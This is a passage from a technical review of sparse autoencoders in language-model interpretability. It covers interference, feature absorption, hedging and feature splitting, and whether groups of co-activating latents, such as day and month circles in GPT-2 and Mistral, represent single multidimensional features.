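This kind of interference can make a co-activation score badly misleading. Suppose the first feature is active on 100 tokens and the second on 80, never on the same token. Without offsets, each feature activates both latents, so both latents fire on all 180 tokens. The latents' Jaccard similarity is then 1, the maximum, even though the features are never active together.

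Training discourages such errors because they make the reconstruction less accurate. In this example, activations of 2 and 1.2 decode to (2.72, 0.96) instead of (2, 0). An encoder can also use different directions from the decoder, and here the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) would separate the two features perfectly. But no linear encoder can cancel all the interference when there are more features than dimensions. The number of false positives that remain depends on which features overlap, which depends partly on which features occur together in the data.

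### How networks arrange correlated features

Elhage and colleagues studied this in toy networks with only two dimensions. In their correlated pairs, both features were always active on the same inputs, though with independent strengths. In their anti-correlated pairs, only one feature could be active at a time.

Given two correlated pairs of features, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles, so they did not interfere. They placed the members of two anti-correlated pairs in opposite directions, which makes the interference within each pair negative, and ReLU removes it. Three correlated pairs do not fit at right angles in two dimensions, so the networks placed the members of each pair side by side. A larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, kept the features within each set nearly at right angles.

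Sometimes the members of a correlated pair merged. If a network has room for only one of two correlated features $a$ and $b$, it represents their shared component, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and drops the difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 then produce the same representation as strengths of 0.2 and 0.8. More pairs merged when the features were active more often. With three correlated pairs, all six features kept their own directions when they were active on less than about 5 per cent of inputs. One pair merged at roughly 5 to 15 per cent, two at 15 to 20 per cent, and all three at 25 to 50 per cent.

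A merged pair is a strong candidate for a unit, because later layers could not distinguish its members. But a search for co-activating latents would miss the pair, because its members share one direction and an SAE trained on this network's activations would represent them with a single latent.

Prieto and colleagues found a different arrangement with more realistic data. They took passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. Each word is a feature, so the true features and their co-activations are known. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these records. When the network had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. The months formed a circle, with words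 such as "Christmas" near the months in which they usually appear.

In this arrangement, interference helps the network because "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". In the simplest case, two words always appear together and the network has one dimension to store them. Each word then supplies half of its own reading and half of its partner's, so both read 1 when both are present. If "December" appears alone, both read 0.5, and the interference produces a false positive for "Christmas".

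The two results differ because the data differ. In Elhage and colleagues' pairs, the difference between the two features' strengths varied considerably and was worth storing. In ordinary text, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, and a network can store those patterns with smaller weights than it would need to keep every word separate. Real language models presumably use a mixture of the two arrangements, as Prieto and colleagues' networks did.

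*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because the concepts are related. In its example, features for a hand game interfere with one another, as do features for a coin, but the two sets do not interfere with each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that correlations in the data can make interference patterns similar across models. It compares the angles between classes in ten separately trained toy models. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the patterns of angles in any two models had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.18. When the inputs had what the paper calls global correlation, the patterns had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.92.

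Li and colleagues found that latents that fire together also tend to have similar decoder directions. If correlations in the data shape both the firing and the directions, then the similar directions don't independently confirm the co-firing pattern, and they are weaker support for treating the groups as units.

### Absorption hides features that are always active together

False negatives can be just as severe. The token "short" starts with S, so a network with one feature for "short" and another for starting with S activates both whenever the token appears. If the features' directions, $s$ and $h$, are orthogonal unit vectors, the activation vector for "short" is $s + h$.

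On "short", an SAE with one latent for each feature would activate both latents with strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. The penalty is lower if the decoder direction of the "short" latent turns to $(s+h)/\sqrt{2}$, which includes the S component. That latent alone, with strength 1.41, then reconstructs the vector perfectly. The encoder row of the "starts with S" latent can become $s - h$, which makes that latent's activation 1 on "sun" but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Reconstruction is as good as before, and the penalty on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1.41.

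Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and produced it in a toy setting. They trained an SAE with four latents on data made from four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the general feature's latent did not fire when the specific feature's latent fired. The latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct.

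They also found the effect in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with the share of true cases it detects, is 0.81. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 has about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that component.

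Ablation confirmed that the model uses this contribution. On "short", removing latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers took the S component out of the latent's direction before ablating it. The model therefore uses the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seems to represent that property does not activate.

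Suppose 1,000 tokens in a sample of 10,000 start with S, and 50 of them are "short". These numbers match the general and specific pair in the earlier table, whose overlap coefficient was 1.00, the maximum. After complete absorption, the general latent is active on 950 tokens, the specific one on 50, and both together on none, so the overlap coefficient falls to zero. A search for feature families like that of O'Neill and colleagues would not link the specific latent to its general parent.

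Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it. Their test works only for properties that researchers already know how to label, because it compares each latent with a linear probe trained to recognise first letters.

### Hedging mixes features that the dictionary cannot hold

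Absorption can occur even when an SAE has a latent for each feature, but a different error appears when it has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that when an SAE doesn't have enough latents to represent two correlated features separately, it tends to assign a latent to one and mix some of the other into that latent.

In one of their examples, the first feature is active alone on 30 per cent of inputs and together with a second feature on another 10 per cent. The second never occurs alone, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second feature on a tenth of the inputs, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the second feature adds a small error when the first occurs alone but removes a much larger one when both occur. The average error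 falls to about 0.07, so minimising reconstruction error favours the mixed latent. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs.

Hedging depended on how the two features were correlated. When the second feature could occur alone but was more likely to occur with the first, a strong sparsity penalty did prevent hedging. When the features occurred together less often than chance, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, which no sparsity penalty removed. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's bias captured some of the missing feature.

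A feature without its own latent cannot appear in a co-activation count, but it can affect the counts for other latents if it is partly mixed into one of them. If the share is positive, that latent may fire in contexts that contain the missing feature but not the latent's own, and coincide there with other latents that belong to those contexts. If the share is negative, the latent is weaker whenever the missing feature is present and may drop below the cut-off. In both cases the mixing exaggerates a relation that exists in the data.

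To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained traces of the newly captured features, their decoder directions should move as the new latents took over those traces. The researchers compared this movement with what random directions would produce. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b. All showed some hedging, and it was much worse at 4,096 latents and below.

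Absorption is worse in wider SAEs and hedging is worse in narrower ones, so changing the width reduces one error but increases the other. A researcher who finds a clean group at one width therefore can't assume that the dictionary's errors are small at that width.

### Why the penalty favours "red triangle"

The sparsity penalty can also lead the autoencoder to merge two features that do not imply each other, such as a colour and a shape in Leask and colleagues' example. If red and triangle each have strength 1 and lie at right angles, the penalty is 1.41 with one latent for the combination and 2 with two separate latents, the same reduction as for "short". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes this as a general incentive to use latents for combinations of factors that often appear together, instead of a latent for each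 factor.

There are more combinations of features than individual features, so an SAE with a limited number of latents does best by reserving them for the most common combinations. Training therefore favors merging the pairs of features that are most often active together, and once a pair is merged into one latent, its co-activation no longer shows up in the latent activations. This is one reason why groups may shrink in wider SAEs, and it would also explain why a "triangle" latent stops activating when someone adds the word "red".

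If the network represents colour and shape separately, the autoencoder combines them into one latent only because of its sparsity penalty. The combined latent still looks like a unit because it has one direction, one activation and probably one sensible label.

### A limit on what the mathematics guarantees

Under some conditions researchers can prove that an SAE will find the right features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, model each activation vector as a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths, and one of their conditions limits co-activation directly. For every pair of features, take the number of inputs on which both are active and divide it by the number on which one of them is. The largest result over all pairs is

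$$\rho_2 = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i} \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of features. Since the maximum covers both orders of each pair, $\rho_2$ is the highest overlap coefficient in the data.

The limit on co-activation is strict. With 256 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.0625, so each feature must share far less than 6 per cent of its inputs with any other. With 16,000 features, it must share far less than about 0.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 256 features, and the share of features it recovered dropped sharply as $\rho_2$ approached the threshold.

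All three invented pairs in the earlier table have overlap coefficients of at least 0.60, many times the limit, so the proof does not cover the kind of data in which researchers look for groups. This does not show that recovery must fail on such data, because the proof only gives conditions under which recovery succeeds, and the experiment used one training method, with random feature directions. But researchers cannot use this guarantee to support a claim that a group of strongly co-activating latents matches a group of features.

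Even where the guarantee applies, another dictionary that fits the same data may split a feature among several latents, as long as they combine to give the original direction.

### Are the members of a group units themselves?

Researchers usually build groups from autoencoder latents, so any faults in the latents carry over to the group. Several results suggest that a latent may be a fragment of a feature or a mixture of several features.

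Feature splitting can divide one feature among several latents. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on the best single latent and then on the best two, and for L the second latent improved it considerably. Splitting need not harm an explanation, since either level of detail may be useful. But a token can't start with both a lower-case and a capital letter, so if the network has one feature for L, its two latents will never be active together and a search for co-activation will not group them.

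Leask and colleagues tested the members more systematically with a method called SAE stitching, in which they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how reconstruction changed. They called a latent novel if it improved reconstruction, because it carried information the smaller SAE lacked, and a reconstruction latent if it made reconstruction worse, because it duplicated information already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the cosine similarity between latents' directions as a guide. In GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the cut-off was 0.4.

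They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. In GPT-2, they went from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288, doubling the size at each step. At each step they first added the larger SAE's novel latents, then replaced the reconstruction latents with their counterparts. Both operations improved reconstruction on average. The smaller SAEs had thus missed some information, so a group found in one of them may lack members because that SAE has no latents for them.

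Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few more basic ones. A latent for "Einstein", for example, split into parts including scientists, Germany and famous people. These parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs do not provide a complete list of indivisible features, and suggested choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

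The evidence that smaller SAEs miss information is stronger than the evidence that larger ones contain combinations. A meta-SAE shows that a direction can be written as a sum, but not that the network computes it as one. If a network places related features close together, as Prieto and colleagues' networks did with related words, a separate feature for Einstein would also lie near the features for scientists and Germany. The meta-SAE is also trained with a sparsity objective, so it could have the same kinds of biases as the SAE it analyses.

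Latents also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on a layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. At that rate, only one or two latents in a typical group of five would also appear in a second SAE. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, even at the same sparsity.

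Groups of latents may be more stable than the individual latents in them. Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that groups of latents remained very stable across training runs. Different SAEs could divide the same region of activation space in different ways and still recover the same region as a whole. If so, stability is a reason to treat some groups, rather than their individual latents, as units, although a stable group could still reflect only a stable pattern in the data.

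### Do SAEs find the right features at all?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether good scores show that an SAE has found the network's features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

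When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, a variant that picks the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, found only 3 of the 3,200. The features in both tests activated independently, so these failures occurred even without the correlations that cause absorption and hedging. TopK's success is also somewhat at odds with Paulo and Belrose's finding that it is the less consistent design on real models, since a method that always recovered the true features would find the same ones each time.

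For real language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn only in part. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with its encoder directions. A third could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The partly random versions came close to the fully trained ones:

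| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Given these scores, sensible labels and successful edits are weak evidence that a dictionary matches the network's features. The scores do not show that trained SAEs are random. The third version is less restricted than it may sound, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one.

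The same baselines would be useful controls for grouping. Latents with random directions also fire together when an activation vector happens to point towards several of them, and they respond to the same regularities in the text. If a partly random SAE gave groups as clear as those from a trained one, we could infer little about the trained dictionary from its groups. Shuffling the activations, as Kendiukhov did, guards against chance coincidences but doesn't rule out groups that random directions would also produce.

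### What a good set of units would look like

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the purpose of a dictionary. They want it to supply atomic interpretable units, meaning basic items to which an explanation can assign influence without dividing them further. They ask what this would require of the match between latents and a chosen set of concepts, and derive five criteria:

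- *Non-redundancy*: no two latents stand for the same concept.
- *Completeness*: every concept has a latent.
- *Monosemanticity*: no latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- *No dead units*: every latent is in use.
- *Sparsity on each input*: only a few latents are active at once, so that people can follow the explanation.

The first four criteria follow from the ideal of one latent for each concept. The fifth, sparsity, is a separate requirement, because a dictionary could match concepts perfectly and still activate thousands of latents on a single input. Sparsity can also conflict with the other four, because pressure towards it causes absorption and favours latents that represent combinations of concepts.

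A dictionary with fewer latents than there are concepts must leave some concepts out or mix them, and one with more must have some idle or redundant latents. But the right number depends on how finely researchers divide the concepts. "Red triangle" is one concept in a list of coloured shapes and two in a list of colours and shapes. Zhang and Wang accept this and require researchers to state the level of detail before testing a dictionary.

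They examined hundreds of SAEs, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, and measured how much of the total activation on an input came from the ten latents that fire most often. The median share was 7.8 per cent, and in some SAEs the share exceeded 30 per cent. The latents that contributed most were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Redundant latents have nearly identical decoder directions, so one activation vector can easily activate several of them. This is a problem for co-activation counts, because a group of such latents may represent one feature several times rather than several features that work together.

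The criteria apply to individual latents and leave open whether a group can count as a unit. If several latents jointly encode one quantity, none of them fully represents it, so the dictionary falls short of the ideal. A researcher could then train a better dictionary or treat the group as the unit. Zhang and Wang call their criteria necessary but not sufficient for causal claims, which depend on how later layers use the latents.

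### Remedies and their limits

The most widely tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Designers put the latents in a fixed order and train the first few hundred, the first few thousand and so on to reconstruct the input without help from the rest. Leaving out a minor term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

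where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty.

The nested losses in Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption. If "starts with S" is among the first thousand latents and "short" comes later, the smallest reconstruction of the word "short" can't use the specific latent, so the general one must fire or part of the vector will be missing. Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka SAEs did much better than other designs on absorption, splitting and combined latents in SAEBench, a standard set of tests. However, the first thousand latents act as a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs are prone to hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the nested losses different weights improved the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminated neither. The general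 latents, which researchers would naturally use as the heads of families, are therefore the most prone to mixing.

Matryoshka SAEs also vary from one training run to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to extract a stable core by training in cycles. After each cycle they kept the smallest set of general latents that accounted for 90 per cent of the measured influence on the model's next-token predictions, froze their encoder directions and retrained everything else. After seven cycles with about 65,000 latents, 197 remained in the core. This shows that a small set can stay useful when the rest of the dictionary changes, but it is weaker evidence that independent training would find the same latents, because each cycle copied the core's encoder directions from the one before.

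Another remedy is to disrupt the patterns in which words appear together in the training text. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) does this and reports less absorption in two language models. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to penalties computed separately for each input. It adds a term computed over whole batches, which encourages the SAE to use the same latents consistently, and reports improvements without worse reconstruction.

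Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes an SAE that selects latents one at a time rather than all at once. It picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. The method suits hierarchies in which the directions for general concepts are orthogonal to those for specific ones, while concepts at the same level overlap. On artificial data of this kind, it preserved the structure better than existing SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs.

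It also removes the false positive in the two-vector example. For the vector (2, 0), the first latent matches best, scoring 2 against the second latent's 1.2. Subtracting the first latent's contribution leaves zero, so the second latent doesn't fire.

The result is less accurate when both features are present. With strengths of 2 and 1, the vector is (2.6, 0.8). The algorithm picks the first latent with strength 2.6, which leaves (0, 0.8), and then the second with strength 0.64. It finds the right pair but overstates the first strength and understates the second. The remainder is always at right angles to the latest choice, but not necessarily to earlier ones. Here it overlaps with the first direction again, although in practice the remainders were often nearly at right angles to all the earlier choices.

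Choosing latents in sequence does not prevent combinations either. If the dictionary has latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", the combined latent has a match score of 1.41 with a red triangle, while the latent for each part scores only 1. The algorithm therefore picks the combined latent first, which leaves nothing for the other two to explain, and no co-activation between red and triangle is recorded.

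## Can a group of features be one feature with several dimensions?

A latent has a single direction, so its activation can show how strongly a property is present but not where an input lies on a map or in a cycle. If a network stores such a position in two or three dimensions, it has one feature there, but an SAE needs several latents to represent it. There would be a strong case for treating those latents as a unit. To assess that case, researchers need a way to distinguish one feature with several dimensions from several features that occupy the same part of activation space.

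### When a feature cannot be divided

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a statistical test. They define a feature of $d$ dimensions as a function that gives $d$ numbers for every input on which it is active. One can picture these numbers as a point, and the feature as the cloud of points from many inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud divides its coordinates into two sets, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy at least one of two conditions:

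$$\text{separable:}\quad p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

$$\text{mixture:}\quad p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

In a separable cloud, $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent. In a mixture, $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and those points do not overlap with the rest. An example is a dog-breed feature with one coordinate per breed, only one of which is nonzero at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

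Real activations are too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;\,b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. Independent quantities have zero mutual information, so a low $S$ means the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin strip. In two dimensions, $v$ and $c$ define a line, and the strip extends on each side of it by $\epsilon$ times the points' typical distance from that line. A high $M_\epsilon$ means the feature is close to a mixture.

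### Why a circle is irreducible

Let $f = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with every angle $\theta$ equally likely. The two coordinates are uncorrelated because the average of their product is zero. But they are still dependent, since the second must be 0 if the first is 1, and must be 1 or −1 if the first is 0. Rotating a circle leaves it unchanged, so no choice of axes removes the dependence.

The circle isn't a mixture either. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value used in the tests, the strip with the most points lies just inside the edge and contains about 22 per cent of them. For two equally common features that are never active together, the share would be at least 50 per cent, because half of the points lie on each axis.

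The argument also applies to separate points, such as the days of the week, as long as there are more than four. In a separable cloud, every value of one coordinate must occur with every value of the other, so the points form a grid. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a grid on a circle has at most four points, and seven days or twelve months can't be separable. Four equally common, evenly spaced seasons would be separable, because rotating them by 45 degrees puts them at the corners of a square whose two coordinates are independent. A line can pass through two of the seven days, which gives a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29, so exact points are slightly closer to a mixture than a continuous circle is.

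### What a sparse autoencoder does with a circle

Two numbers specify any point on a circle, but two latents can't cover a circle centred on zero. Their activations are never negative, so they reach only the region between their directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on points from such a circle. In each SAE, the latents' directions were spread around the circle and each latent fired only on its own arc, a pattern researchers call tiling.

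The sparsity penalty favors using more latents to represent a circle, even though the circle has only two dimensions. Suppose an SAE without offsets reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest directions, which are an angle $\delta$ apart. The total activation is 1 for a point that lies on one direction and $1/\cos(\delta/2)$ for a point halfway between two. The halfway total is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24, so each extra latent lowers the loss a little.

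With eight latents in this arrangement, each is active on a quarter of the circle and overlaps with each neighbour on an eighth of the circle. Neighbours therefore have a Jaccard similarity of one third. Of the 28 possible pairs, only the 8 neighbouring ones are ever active together. If the data contain separate points, even neighbours may never be active on the same input. For example, the day latents in GPT-2 Small fired on one day each, and they were grouped only because they were linked to a shared hub.

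Engels and colleagues' example of a separable feature, latitude and longitude, is the reverse case. Any token that names a place has both, so if an SAE gives each its own latent, the two can be active together every time. Yet in an idealised world where latitude and longitude are independent, they are still two features. Under this definition, co-activation is neither necessary nor sufficient for several latents to represent one feature.

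The example has to be idealised because real towns follow coastlines and rivers, so their latitudes and longitudes are not independent, whichever axes are used. Applied strictly, the definition could therefore count latitude and longitude as one irreducible feature because of where people live, even if the network handled them separately, which is a weakness. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and does not involve interventions, and that the two indices make reducibility a matter of degree.

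### Finding circles from directions

Grouping latents by co-activation can miss those that lie around a circle, so Engels and colleagues grouped them by direction. They linked latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold and took the connected components as groups. They also used spectral clustering. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors from its latents alone and examined the resulting points along their main directions of variation.

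Linking latents by cosine similarity works well when many latents are spaced around a circle. With eight evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and with 24 they have a similarity of 0.97. Links between neighbours therefore connect the whole circle, even though opposite latents have a similarity of −1. With only three evenly spaced latents, each pair would have a similarity of −0.5, so none would be linked.

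In GPT-2, the search found groups for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, it found groups for the days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of variation. The first direction was an overall intensity that changed the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

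The researchers picked out these groups by eye, then checked whether the indices would have found them. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, ranked by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When the researchers combined the same two measurements in another way, months fell to 105th. The indices therefore help narrow a search, but a researcher examining only the top few groups could miss a real circle. Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why they found so few interpretable examples. Other features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to find them, or there may be few to find.

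### Changing the day inside a model

To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". They used every combination of seven days and seven intervals, and did the same for the twelve months:

| Model | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
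| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months but can't do the task, so a circular arrangement doesn't by itself show that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, the researchers trained a linear probe to find a plane in which the days or months form a circle. They moved the model's position in that plane from one day to another and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. If the circle represents the day, the model should answer as though the prompt had named the new day. In the early layers, this change worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt containing the new day. The effect disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

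The plane found by clustering latents also worked. The researchers subtracted Mistral's score for the new answer from its score for the original, so a negative gap favours the new answer. In layer 8, the average gap was −2.58 with a probe trained directly on the activations and −2.01 with one restricted to the SAE's plane. When they applied the layer 8 probes to layer 6, the direct probe failed, with a gap of 0.03, while the SAE-based one reached −2.32.

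These experiments averaged away everything else, so they show that the circle is enough to change the answer, but they don't rule out that the model also stores the day elsewhere. A further experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the circle's two coordinates together. The researchers placed Mistral's activation at many points in the plane, including points well inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended on the angle. Neither coordinate alone determines the angle, so later layers must combine the two.

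The circle also has meaningful points between the days. Phrases meaning "very early" on a given day moved Mistral's activation towards the previous day, and phrases meaning "very late" moved it towards the next. This makes the feature look more like a continuous representation of time than seven labels that happen to lie in a ring.

### How many latents can one feature take up?

A circle is a simple manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which the values of one concept lie. If finer tiling keeps lowering the loss, a common manifold could take latents away from rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* works out when this would happen. In its model, training divides $N$ latents among the features so as to minimise

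$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the remaining loss when it is active. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. If all features were like this, the SAE would assign one latent to each of the $N$ most common.

For a manifold, the loss can keep falling as latents are added. The model lets it fall in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$, and lets the frequency of the $i$th most common feature fall in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the loss on each manifold soon becomes too small to be worth reducing further, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, the number found grows only as

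$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the exponent is 0.75, so an SAE with 100 times as many latents would find only about 32 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the remaining latents tiled the manifold.

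The model assumes that features lie in orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves only one of them, which absorption and superposition both violate. It also depends on the shape of the manifold. When the researchers let points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. The weekday feature in GPT-2 varies in this way, because its radius changes with intensity. The study does not establish whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale.

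### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes tiling from a tidier solution called capture. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a given error. The group can have no more latents than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions. A circle has one degree of freedom but lies in a plane, so its group can have up to two latents.

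Two latents can capture a circle if it is not centred on zero. For example, if a circle of radius 1 is centred on (2, 2) and the two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates are always positive, so both latents are active at every point. Engels and colleagues' definition ignores shifts, so it treats this circle like one centred on zero. An SAE could therefore represent the same irreducible shape with latents that always fire together or with latents most of which never fire together.

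The paper proves that capture follows under strict conditions: the dictionary must contain a suitable set of $k$ directions, reconstruction must be accurate, and any two directions in the dictionary must overlap by less than $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is one third, but with eight evenly spaced tiles, neighbouring tiles already overlap by more than that. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one that picks latents step by step.

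Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, the latents divide the manifold into nearly separate regions, and usually only one or a few fire at a time. In dilution, several redundant latents fire at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. The researchers produced both in SAEs with 512 latents by varying how many latents could be active at once. Each data point combined four of 48 artificial manifolds, which ranged from lines and circles to spheres and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few latents could be active, came closest to capture when about four could, and diluted them when many more could.

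The researchers trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstruction of days, colours, temperatures and other concepts kept improving as they added latents, well past the number that capture would need, which is evidence of dilution. Among the latents that responded to years, some fired on one year in every ten, following the final digit, while others carried information about the decade. None of these latents would make sense under the label "year", but together they identify a particular year.

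The manifolds were also more stable than the latents, much as Papadimitriou and colleagues found for groups of latents across training runs. When the researchers compared SAEs of different designs, the latents' directions matched poorly, but the activations on inputs from a single manifold formed very similar coordinate systems.

### Structural and correlational co-activation

The same study distinguishes two reasons why latents fire together. In structural co-activation, the latents span or tile one manifold. In correlational co-activation, they represent separate concepts that appear together in the data, such as smoke and sirens. Counting how often latents fire together doesn't show which reason applies.

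The researchers' solution is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each latent as $s_i = 1$ if active and −1 if not, and fits the probability of the whole pattern:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$, and it is zero if the other latents fully explain their relationship. Couplings are typically positive under capture and negative under shattering, while dilution produces a mixture. Grouping latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign, can therefore recover latents that exclude each other as well as latents that fire together.

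The study classifies a group by averaging the signs of its couplings. If the 8 neighbouring pairs on the eight-latent circle had positive couplings and the other 20 pairs had negative ones, the average would be (8 − 20)/28, or −0.43. Whether that counts as shattering or dilution depends on a threshold the researcher chooses.

On the artificial data, groups found this way reproduced the shape of every type of manifold. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group that the researchers had not known about, for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing.

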